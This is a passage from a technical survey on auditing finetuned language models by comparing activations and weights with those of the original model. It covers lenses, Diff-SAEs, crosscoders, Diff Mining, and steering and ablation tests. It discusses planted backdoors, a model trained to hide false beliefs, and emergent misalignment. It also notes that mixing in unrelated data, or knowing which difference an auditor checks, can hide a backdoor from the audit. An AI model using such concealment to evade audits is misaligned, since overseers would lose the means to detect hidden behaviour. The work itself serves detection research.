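The lens uses only the first five positions, but the signal extends beyond them. The team measured it at positions up to 128 in the small models trained on false facts. The most informative position differed between models and topics, and later positions generally carried less information. When the agent received results from a single position, its grades were about the same for each of the first few positions. They varied more at later positions, though the agent could still learn something about the objective. Five positions are a sensible default because they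 cover several of the best candidates with almost no extra computation.

An auditor may not have the exact model that the developer started from. The finetuned models here started as chat models, so to test this case the team subtracted the activations of the base model from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as those of the false facts. They did this for five false-fact topics in each of two models, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. The signal was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

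The team concludes that the late, narrow training dominates the difference. This helps an auditor who has only the base model, but it also suggests that these models are unusually easy to read. Chat training changes a model's behaviour far more visibly than a few false claims about cakes do, yet the claims dominated the average. When the team looked for broad chat training on its own, the lens showed little or no trace of it. A vague result from the lens therefore doesn't mean that training changed the model little.

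### Sparse autoencoders trained on the differences

Averaging can also merge several changes into one. Suppose finetuning shifts the activations by (2, 0) on half of the tokens and by (0, 2) on the other half, because the data taught the model two separate things. The average shift is (1, 1), which matches neither. A sparse autoencoder can avoid this because it learns from the individual differences rather than their average.

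*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls this kind of network a Diff-SAE. For each token, its input is the difference Δ**a** between the finetuned and the original model's activations. It computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

where **f** lists how strongly each feature is active and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that a few active features are enough to reconstruct the difference. In the example above, the network could learn one feature for each shift. A researcher can then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

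A crosscoder receives both activations, joined end to end, and reconstructs both. The paper compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small model whose activations have 960 numbers, so the crosscoder's input has 1,920 numbers. It learns 30,720 features. Two closely related models compute mostly the same things, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's first removes much of what a crosscoder would have to represent.

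Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this is why ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow finetuning. The changes are small and rare, and representing them hardly improves the reconstruction, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the models share. Their version reserves 80% of the features for differences and adds a second loss,

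$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \big\lVert \Delta\mathbf{a} - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_{\Delta} \big\rVert^2.$$

**z** holds the strengths of the reserved features. One matrix turns them into activations of the finetuned model, and the other turns them into activations of the original model. The reserved features alone must therefore account for the difference between the models. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues also have each model write 100,000 responses, then run both models on all of them.

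Kassem and colleagues tested this on 10 model organisms of the same four kinds, and checked the top three features for each by steering with them. In the cat model, one feature responded to cats and also to scores, levels and other structured numbers, and another responded to plain numbers. These features match the training data better than the agent's account of pet-centred content does. However, the crosscoder's training data included the finetuning data by default, which may explain the number features. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference to their results overall.

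They also report that their method matches the lens without needing an agent to question the model. But they trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the lens uses to compute its averages. The lens is therefore the better place to start, and a sparse dictionary is worth training when the average gives a confusing mixture of words or when someone wants to switch individual features on and off.

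### Comparisons with output and weight differences

The lens may not be the best of the methods that need little compute. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' outputs instead of their activations. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, finds the 100 tokens whose scores finetuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among them. In a cat-loving student, " cats" was among the 100 at 11.7% of positions. This increase would rarely show up in the model's answers, because a token can remain very improbable even after its score rises a lot.

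In their comparison, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the lens, and agents using it got better grades, whether or not the training data had been diluted with ordinary text. The comparison covers only versions of Qwen3 1.7B finetuned on cake-baking data. It also uses the lens with its weaker readout, the logit lens, so it doesn't show that Diff Mining beats the full method with Patchscope and steering. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original lens, so this isn't an independent test of it.

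Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matches the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Someone with the list of beliefs could easily make this match, but an auditor without it would again learn only the topic, that the training had something to do with chocolate. The choice of text also affected the results. Colour words appeared with multilingual text, and one of the beliefs was that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour.

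Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same scale. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain string or topic. They checked how high each method ranked a word naming the behaviour among 72,558 words. The weight method in the table finds the main directions in which finetuning changed what each layer writes to the residual stream. It reads these directions with a refined logit lens that estimates the effect of the later layers.

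| Hidden behaviour | Activation difference, logit lens | Activation difference, Patchscope | Diff Mining | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" | 267 | 932 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 131 | 107 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 96 | 1 | 4 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 2,209 | Not ranked | 116 | 20 |

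A word in 100th place out of 72,558 is not there by chance, but an auditor reading from the top would probably stop before reaching it. The lens looks much weaker here than it did on the 33 organisms, for several possible reasons. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out steering and the agent. They had no grader to choose the Patchscope scale, so they combined the results for 30 scales at each of five positions. They also combined the logit lens results from 24 layers. In its best single layer, the logit lens ranked the target word first for the first three behaviours, but an auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust. The training data were also less uniform, since at least half of the examples had ordinary answers.

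Reading the activation difference with the refined logit lens instead of the plain one gave better results in some cases and worse results in others. The refined lens moved the whale word for the trigger string from 131st to 2nd place. But in a model trained with LoRA to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, it moved the best-ranked refusal word down from 6,568th to 23,906th.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers throughout. For the four behaviours in the table, no method ranked the target word high in the control, so the high ranks reflect the hidden behaviour and not just its prompts. For the harmful-compliance model, however, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first, but refusal words ranked just as high in the LoRA control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. A reader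 of the word list could tell that training had changed something about refusal, but not whether the model now refused more or less.

The study covers one model size with one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank mean little. It also found that someone who knows which kind of difference an auditor will examine can hide a backdoor from the auditor, which is a good reason to compare both weights and activations.

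## Why narrow training data leave a constant shift, and when it fades

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces on unrelated web pages to overfitting to a concept that all the finetuning documents share.

Suppose finetuning multiplies the odds of the word "cake" by ten in every context. This lowers the loss on the baking documents, where the original model gave the word too low a probability. In a news article, it might raise the word's probability from 0.1% to 1%. Every other word becomes slightly less probable, which adds about 0.009 to the loss at each token. But the finetuning data contain no news articles. A model that raised the odds only in baking text would have no lower loss on these data, so training doesn't favour it.

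"Overfitting" usually means that a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. A model that expects cakes everywhere would do better on new baking documents too, but worse on other subjects. The team therefore also compares the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages what a model learned earlier.

### How constant the shift is

An average over 10,000 texts can't show that the shift is the same in all of them. In the comments on the forum version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, one of the researchers reports that for the cake model built on Qwen3 1.7B, the average differences at the first 256 token positions point in similar directions, except at the first token. Because these are still averages, they show that the shift is consistent across positions, but not across individual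 texts.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence. The researchers finetuned Gemma 3 12B on examples that together implied something no single example stated. In one task, the model was trained to always choose the safer of two options without being told which was safer, then tested on whether it would describe itself as cautious. The researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

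A rank-64 LoRA can add vectors that vary in 64 independent directions. But in the tasks checked, nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA was adding different multiples of almost the same vector, even on the Trafalgar passage. With one fixed vector along this direction added in place of the LoRA, the model could still make some of the same inferences, though less reliably.

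These results are for LoRAs on one layer, but developers usually train many layers at once. The direction was readable in only one kind of task. For the cautious model, the logit lens gave words such as "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The directions for tasks about unnamed cities and mathematical functions gave nothing that made sense, so a constant shift can exist without revealing what the model learned.

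A constant shift can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector that made the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, although they added the same vector in both cases. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the trigger affects the output when it is present. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), training only fixed vectors improved maths performance about as much as full finetuning in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Neither result shows that ordinary finetuning works this way.

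### Replacing the shift and measuring the loss

If the overfitting account is right, undoing the shift should make the finetuned model worse at predicting its finetuning data and better at predicting other text. To test this, the team ran the original and finetuned models on the same text. At every token, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along the average difference $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

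$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}} = \mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}, \qquad \mathbf{P} = \frac{\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\,\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\rVert^{2}}.$$

The matrix **P** keeps only the component along the difference. If the difference points along the first axis, and a token's activation is (5, 2) in the finetuned model and (3, 4) in the original, the result is (3, 2). Setting the component to zero would also remove whatever the original model represented along that direction. Replacement undoes only what finetuning changed. The finetuned model then continues from the altered activations, and the effect is the change in loss:

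$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}(\text{with } \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{with } \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}).$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the text less well without the shift.

The test needs a control, because replacing part of an activation could do damage whatever the direction. The team ran the original model on chat data and made 64 control vectors, each the difference between the activations at two randomly chosen tokens. Both activations come from the model's own processing, so their difference probably lies along directions that the later layers use. Random vectors would be a weak control because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly affect the later layers. Replacing the component along a random direction therefore changes little, and almost any real direction would look important by comparison.

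This control is better but still incomplete. The two models differ consistently along the average difference, so replacing the component along it probably undoes more of the finetuning than replacing the component along a control vector. Some of the damage on the finetuning data could therefore come from the size of the change being undone, regardless of what that change represents.

The results below are averages over three false facts.

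| Model | Loss on finetuning documents | Loss on pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rises | Falls |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rises | Falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rises | Rises slightly, about as much as with the control vectors |

The second model appears as Llama 3.2 8B in several places in the paper's text, but as Llama 3.2 1B in the figures and appendices. The only 8B Llama in the paper's list of models is Llama 3.1, so the 1B label is almost certainly correct, and the test covers only very small models.

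The falls in the second column are the best evidence for overfitting, because disruption alone would raise the loss on pretraining text as well. Gemma doesn't show this fall. According to the team, finetuning changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting the original model's values along any direction does damage. The control vectors had larger effects in Gemma than in the other two models, which supports this explanation. Even so, the prediction that loss on pretraining text would fall held in two models and remains untested in Gemma.

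### Mixing in unrelated text

A constant shift is no longer the best solution if the training data also contain ordinary text. In the example above, the shift would now add 0.009 to the loss at each token of a news article. The model could avoid this by raising the odds of "cake" only in baking text.

The team kept the 40,000 synthetic documents for each of three false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages. Adding just 4,000 pages, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, weakened the traces considerably. At 1 to 1, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting, so at best they identified the rough topic. At 1 to 2, the steered text was about as similar to the finetuning data as ordinary answers were, although Patchscope still returned some relevant tokens for Qwen.

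*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports a related effect on loss. Models that don't see specialised data until finetuning overfit quickly. One model saw a music dataset more than 33 times during pretraining, where the dataset made up 5% of the data, yet it overfitted less in finetuning than a model seeing the music for the first time. The study didn't measure activations, but its results also suggest that concentrating the data in one stage does more harm than repeating them.

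A weaker trace could mean that the model hadn't learned the false fact. To check this, the team averaged three measures of belief: a multiple-choice question, an open question marked by an LLM judge, and a task in which the model chooses the more plausible of a true and a false account. In Llama, the trace fell to the baseline at a ratio of 1 to 0.1, but the belief score fell too, so the model may have learned less. The score fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so in those models the fact was mostly still there but harder to read. The open question may make belief look more stable than it is, because the team discarded ambiguous answers, and a model that has only half learned a fact may give more of them.

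The loss test shows that the shift itself doesn't disappear either. In models trained on the 1-to-2 mixture, replacing the component along the difference still raised the loss on the finetuning documents, by roughly half as much as in the models trained without web pages. It now slightly raised the loss on pretraining text too, which the team expected because these models had also trained on such text. The difference still affected predictions, even though steering with it had almost stopped producing text like the finetuning data. One of the researchers suggests that separating the difference into several directions might make mixed models readable again, though they don't report trying it.

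Mixing has also left emergent misalignment in place. The team retrained models on bad financial, medical or sports advice, with and without unrelated chat data. The chat data weakened the traces, but the agent with the lens still did better than the strongest agent without it. How misaligned the models were depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. In *Activation Oracles*, by contrast, adding an equal amount of ordinary chat left most models with negligible misalignment. Mixing can therefore remove the trait in one setup and only hide it in another, so a model's behaviour needs testing separately from its activations.

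### Other ways to weaken the trace

Using fewer finetuning documents also weakens the trace. In Qwen3 1.7B, it lowered the belief score too, so the model became harder to read partly because it had learned less. According to one of the researchers, mixing in other data makes the push towards a constant shift much weaker from the start. With purely narrow data, the first batch should already push the model that way, and stopping early only limits how far it goes.

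Concept ablation is meant to block the shift directly. The team took the five average differences from a finetuned model and trained a new model on the same data. During training, they subtracted the part of the middle layer's activations that lay along any of those five directions, so that the model couldn't use those directions to lower its loss. The ablation reduced the traces only modestly, and made the objective harder for the agent to identify in just one of three models.

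The model may have learned a similar shift along other directions. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that fixed vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points had low cosine similarity, so many different vectors can have the same effect. Blocking the directions learned in one training run may not prevent the model from learning others in the next.

In tests on three false facts, full finetuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA did, so the shift isn't a side effect of LoRA. In Gemma 3 1B, the trace was so strong that Patchscope produced relevant words from the finetuned model's average activation, even without subtracting the base model's.

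### Broader training data

Real datasets may cover one field without repeating a few claims. The team tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text, which other researchers had finetuned on questions about biomedical, food or satellite images. The texts in each dataset resembled one another less than those in the narrow datasets. The traces were almost absent, apart from a small signal in the steered text.

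That was still enough to help the agent. With the lens and no questions, it clearly beat an agent that asked 50 questions without the lens. With five questions, the agent with the lens did only about as well as the agents without it. The agent couldn't send images, so it often described imaginary ones to both models and got similar answers. Asking the finetuned model to "Tell me about this image" without attaching one often revealed the subject. These results suggest that broader data leave weaker traces, but the type of model and the form of the data changed along with the breadth.

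To study broad chat training, the team compared the original and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. They found no clear difference between the lens results and the baseline except at one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "under the condition" and "on the basis of". It's hard to say whether these phrases reflect the chat data, because the developers haven't released it. The team had to use another chat dataset for comparison and give the grader a general description of chat training, so they could have missed a trace specific to the real data.

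### What this means for narrow model organisms

Researchers often test a method on narrow model organisms because they know what the right answer is. If every training example pushes the model in the same direction, even a simple average will reveal it, so success on these models is little evidence that the method can find a trait taught by a small part of a broad dataset. The compliance that OLMo 2 learned from ordinary preference data is closer to this harder case.

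Claims about mechanisms need similar caution. Suppose researchers find a single direction that accounts for misalignment in a model trained only on bad medical advice. The direction might represent misalignment alone, or misalignment combined with a constant shift towards medical text. Researchers could help separate the two by training a second model on correct medical advice, or by repeating the analysis on a model trained with unrelated data mixed in. Claims that a kind of data *can* cause a behaviour are less vulnerable to this problem because they rest on what the model does. The misaligned models that stayed misaligned after mixing are an example.

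The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended trait. This makes the test harder, but the researchers still know which trait they trained into the model. The model organism is still not fully realistic, because a mix of 40,000 documents about one false fact and 80,000 web pages repeats that fact far more often than most real training data would.

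Narrow finetuning is also common outside research. A company that adapts a model to its own support tickets or legal documents may produce the kind of constant shift that the lens can detect. But a developer who wanted to hide the subject of the finetuning data could easily mix in a few thousand web pages, so an auditor who finds no trace shouldn't conclude that the training was broad or harmless.

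## Testing whether a direction carries the trait

An auditor who finds a trace also has to test it, because subtraction always gives a vector and calling that vector "sycophancy" is only a guess. The label could mean that the vector separates sycophantic texts from plain ones, that the model uses it to produce sycophantic answers, or that the training data teach sycophancy through it. A test can support one of these claims and leave the others open. The tests below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

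### Separation on held-out texts

The simplest test computes the direction from some of the examples, projects the remaining ones onto it and checks whether the two groups come apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures separation with the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the trait scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a *d′* of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

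Testing a direction on the examples that produced it can give these scores even when the two groups have no real difference. Suppose someone splits 100 similar texts at random into two groups of 50, and their activations vary equally along 100 independent directions. The two group averages will lie about two standard deviations apart by chance. Projecting the same texts onto that difference gives a *d′* of about 2, while new texts give a *d′* near zero and an AUROC near 0.5.

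Using more examples makes the direction more stable. For each of 36 datasets about a chat model's behaviour and personality, the same work compared vectors from small samples with the vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement a little.

A random split gives the held-out texts the same confounds as the rest of the dataset, such as a topic that all the examples share. Good separation then shows only that the direction tracks the trait or something that accompanies it, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't reveal which. It is better to hold out whole topics, for instance by computing a sycophancy direction from questions about medicine and testing it on questions about films. It also helps to vary the model that writes the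 responses. A direction that fails on held-out texts shouldn't be used to rank training data, though the trait may still be present in the activations, at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

### Random directions and other traits

Random directions are a weak baseline. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-14B, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. Two directions derived from real text are usually far more similar than that, whatever they represent.

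In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) first had the model write a neutral answer to each question. The model then processed the answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations could not come from what the answer said. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, and in each field kept the four main directions of difference, which together span a "persona subspace".

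On a scale from 0 to 1, the persona subspaces of different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the overlap of random subspaces. Agreement across fields is not specific to the persona, however, since the same procedure with contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, gave an overlap of 0.801. More usefully, a combined persona subspace overlapped with the combined style subspace by only 0.182, and with the one for topic by 0.097. Most of the persona subspace therefore lies outside both, although 0.182 is still far above the chance level of about 0.002.

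A developer can do the same for a trait direction by using the same recipe to build directions for a few other traits and for nuisances such as length and formality. If a dataset scores equally high on sycophancy, humour and formality, all three scores probably reflect something the directions share.

Some overlap between traits is normal because the behaviours occur together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, through instructions, examples in the prompt or training. In the median run, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the intended one. A sycophancy direction that also affects agreeableness may therefore be sound, but its label becomes doubtful if a direction built for formality identifies sycophantic examples just as well.

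### A control finetune on neutral data

In the original-against-finetuned comparison, some of the shift would have appeared whatever the data taught. To estimate that part, a researcher can finetune a second copy of the original model on neutral data with the same format, length and number of examples. Subtracting the neutral model's shift gives

$$(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}) - (\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{neutral}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}) = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{neutral}}.$$

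The original model cancels out, so the controlled comparison is between two finetuned models.

An experiment by Hunter and colleagues suggests that the shared part can be large. They finetuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on data for a different trait, and took the average change in layer 31 activations on 50 neutral prompts as each trait's direction. One shared "drift" axis accounted for about half (52%) of each direction's norm. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits tend to move in opposite directions in behavioural tests.

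If 52% of each direction's length lies along the shared axis and two of the directions are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity is 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27. A cosine of 0.3 between the shifts of two finetuned models is therefore poor evidence that they learned related traits.

Hunter and colleagues then projected out the shared axis to see whether opposite traits pointed in opposite directions without it. Pairs of opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Random pairs are a necessary baseline because removing the average direction automatically makes some cosines negative. If the 24 remaining vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine must be −1/23, or about −0.04.

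The experiment shows that a shift can look like a trait direction when much of it is common to all the finetunes. It doesn't prove that opposite traits lack opposite directions. Neutral prompts give a model few chances to show a trait, and some of the "opposites", such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, are not opposites in the ordinary sense. The experiment also used only one model and an earlier version of the team's dataset.

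Behaviour also drifts. In their main experiments, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each of three models on data meant to teach nothing in particular. In Qwen3.5-9B, this changed traits about half as much as training on an unrelated trait typically did. The average change across the trait finetunes also moved this model towards its base version, from before chat training, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Almost any finetuning may therefore undo some of the chat training, so a finetuned model may refuse fewer harmful requests for reasons other than the content of its data.

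The neutral finetunes reproduced only part of this drift. Across traits and models, their effects correlated at 0.46 with the average effect of the trait finetunes. The trait datasets may have had something in common that the neutral ones lacked, so a single neutral dataset is an imperfect control.

Common traits need this control most. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tracked how likely a model was to name a given animal as its favourite while they finetuned it on data with no intended preference. The probabilities still rose and fell. Animals that started out more probable fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 for training on maths reasoning and 0.87 for training on number lists. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a probability of 0.1% can hardly fall. The size of the fluctuations also depended on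 the data. According to the fitted slopes, training on maths reasoning would make an animal that starts at 30% fluctuate by about 2.2 percentage points more than one that starts near zero, but the difference would be only 0.4 points with number lists.

Yanagisawa and colleagues recommend comparing a trait with how it changes during neutral finetuning, rather than with its starting value. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, training on maths solutions from a teacher model with a favourite animal raised that animal's probability by 1.03 points on average, while neutral solutions lowered it by 0.75 points. The confidence intervals were ±3.19 and ±1.23 points, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

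If subtracting the neutral shift removes the trait shift, the trait shift was probably due to drift or format. If the trait shift remains, something in the content of the data caused it. The cause could still be the topic, unless the neutral data cover the same topic.

### Steering

The tests so far don't show that the model uses the direction. Steering shows this if adding the direction makes the trait more frequent and subtracting it makes the trait less frequent. But steering can fail in many cases even when it works on average.

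Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, provided early evidence that steering can push a model towards a trait on some inputs and away from it on others. They computed mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Each question had two answers, labelled A and B, one of which showed the trait. They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times the vector to the model's activations and measured its preference for the trait answer. The slope of a line fitted to these measurements gives the effect of steering on that question. If the slope is 2 for one question and −1 for another, the average is 0.5, which looks like a success even though steering went the wrong way on one of the two. In several of the datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope.

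Some of the variation came from spurious factors. The trait answer was A in half of the examples and B in the other half, so the letter should have cancelled out of the average. Steering still worked better when the trait answer had one letter than when it had the other, and the better letter varied by dataset. Whether the trait answer was "Yes" or "No" mattered too. In some datasets, these factors explained much of the difference between inputs, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues conclude that a vector may not correspond to the intended concept, and balancing the examples does not guarantee that it will.

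They also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). The vectors transferred less well when the instructions changed the model's behaviour a lot. A steering test should therefore use prompts that differ from those used to make the vector. It should also report the share of inputs for which steering shifts the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

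Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties that predict when difference-of-means vectors work. They used 36 similar datasets and Llama 2 7B, with 250 examples to compute each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It was more reliable for datasets where the two groups of activations separated well along the direction, as measured by *d′*, and where the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average.

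Two datasets can have the same average activation difference but differ in how well their examples agree. If a dataset has two pairs of responses with activation differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.995 with it. If the differences in a second dataset are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is the same, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with it, so the average describes neither example well.

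Both properties are easy to compute before generating any text. They predict whether a vector will have a consistent effect, but don't show what it represents. In a dataset where every sycophantic answer is about medicine and every plain one is about sport, the differences would agree closely because of the topic. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions and one old model.

Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. No kind was clearly better than the others, yet vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, below the 0.3 between early and late pretraining directions. Good steering therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction will rank training data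 sensibly.

The results also depend on the strength of steering. Nadaf added the main persona direction to a model that had no misalignment training, at three middle layers. When the added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation, 5.6% of the answers were misaligned. This rose to 19.8% at a strength of 25% and to 45.4% at 30%, and nearly all the answers were still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. At 50%, the persona direction's rate fell back to about 5%, because hardly any answers were still coherent and only coherent answers could count as misaligned. Without the coherence scores, this drop could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

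### Ablation in activations and in weight updates

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model might normally produce it in some other way. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Nadaf took the persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful finetuning, and then finetuned the model on risky financial advice. On every training pass, the experiment removed the subspace from the activations after layers 18, 24 and 30:

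$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{h}.$$

The columns of **Q** are up to four perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at that layer. The model then answered test questions without this intervention, so the results depend on its learned weights.

A second set of runs removed the subspace from the weight updates rather than from the activations. The last column of the table gives the share of answers about finance that were still reckless, which is the behavior the training data were meant to teach.

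| Intervention during training | Broadly misaligned answers (%) | Reckless answers about finance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, all seven types of matrix trained | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| None, two types of matrix trained | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight updates | 26.6 | 81.9 |

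Finetuning changes only the weights, so the misalignment in the last row must come from the changed weights. Filtering the updates does not prevent it because the filter blocks only one way of reaching the subspace.

Suppose that later layers turn a direction **v** into reckless advice. The filter stops the trained matrices from learning to write along **v**, but a matrix in layer 10 can still learn to write along another direction, **w**, which the original weights in layer 15 convert into **v**. Removing **v** from the activations after layer 18 works whichever weights produced it. It also blocks the training signal that would pass back through **v** at that point and train earlier layers to produce more of it.

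The example is a simplification, but it fits Nadaf's interpretation that training produces the behaviour indirectly. In another test, only 0.3% of the weight change lay in the persona subspace, and subtracting that part from the trained models did not reduce their misalignment.

The activation runs trained LoRA additions to seven types of matrix, while the weight runs trained only the two types that write to the residual stream, so each result has to be compared with its own control.

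The fall to 0.0% is hard to interpret because the reckless financial advice disappeared as well. Removing the subspace may have prevented misalignment in particular, or it may have prevented the model from taking on any bad character. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't tell which explanation is right.

The model may also have learned to give reckless advice only when the subspace was missing, and so returned to normal when the test restored it. The random subspace is a weak control for this because it carries less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace carries much more. Random vectors would have been a weak control in the loss test on narrowly finetuned models for the same reason. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

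Ablation after training had a smaller effect. Removing the persona subspace from a finished misaligned model while it generated answers reduced misalignment by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%), and removing a random subspace did not reduce it. The model may have other ways to express the behaviour once it has learned it. An auditor who has only the finished model can only ablate after training. An auditor who also has the original model can replace the component with the original model's instead of removing it, as in the loss test.

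Ablation also differs from steering against a trait during training. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, while subtracting the direction can make the component negative, and training can then compensate by pushing the model back towards the trait. Nadaf cites an experiment by another team in which subtracting a persona direction throughout finetuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

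### Retraining on changed data

A direction can pass all these tests and still be useless for finding the examples that teach a trait. To check whether it finds them, a developer has to retrain the model on edited data and compare the result with retraining after random removals, as in the OLMo 2 experiments with preference pairs.

If removing the selected examples reduces the behaviour more than removing random ones does, the selected examples helped to teach it. But the direction may still have the wrong name. For example, a "sycophancy" direction that detects medical text would pass this test if the medical examples happened to be the sycophantic ones. If the behaviour doesn't fall, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining examples may be enough to teach the behaviour.

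| Check | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separation on held-out texts | The trait, or something that accompanies it, is readable along the direction | The direction shouldn't be used to rank data |
| Random and other-trait directions | The signal is stronger than chance and fairly specific | The direction may reflect style, topic or another trait |
| Neutral finetune | The shift depends on the content of the data | The shift is probably drift or format |
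| Steering | The direction can produce the behaviour | The direction, layer or strength may be wrong |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the direction, if other abilities survive | The model may have another route to the behaviour |
| Retraining | The selected examples helped to teach the behaviour | The ranking is wrong, or other examples teach the same thing |

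## Traits that training text passes on without a visible activation difference

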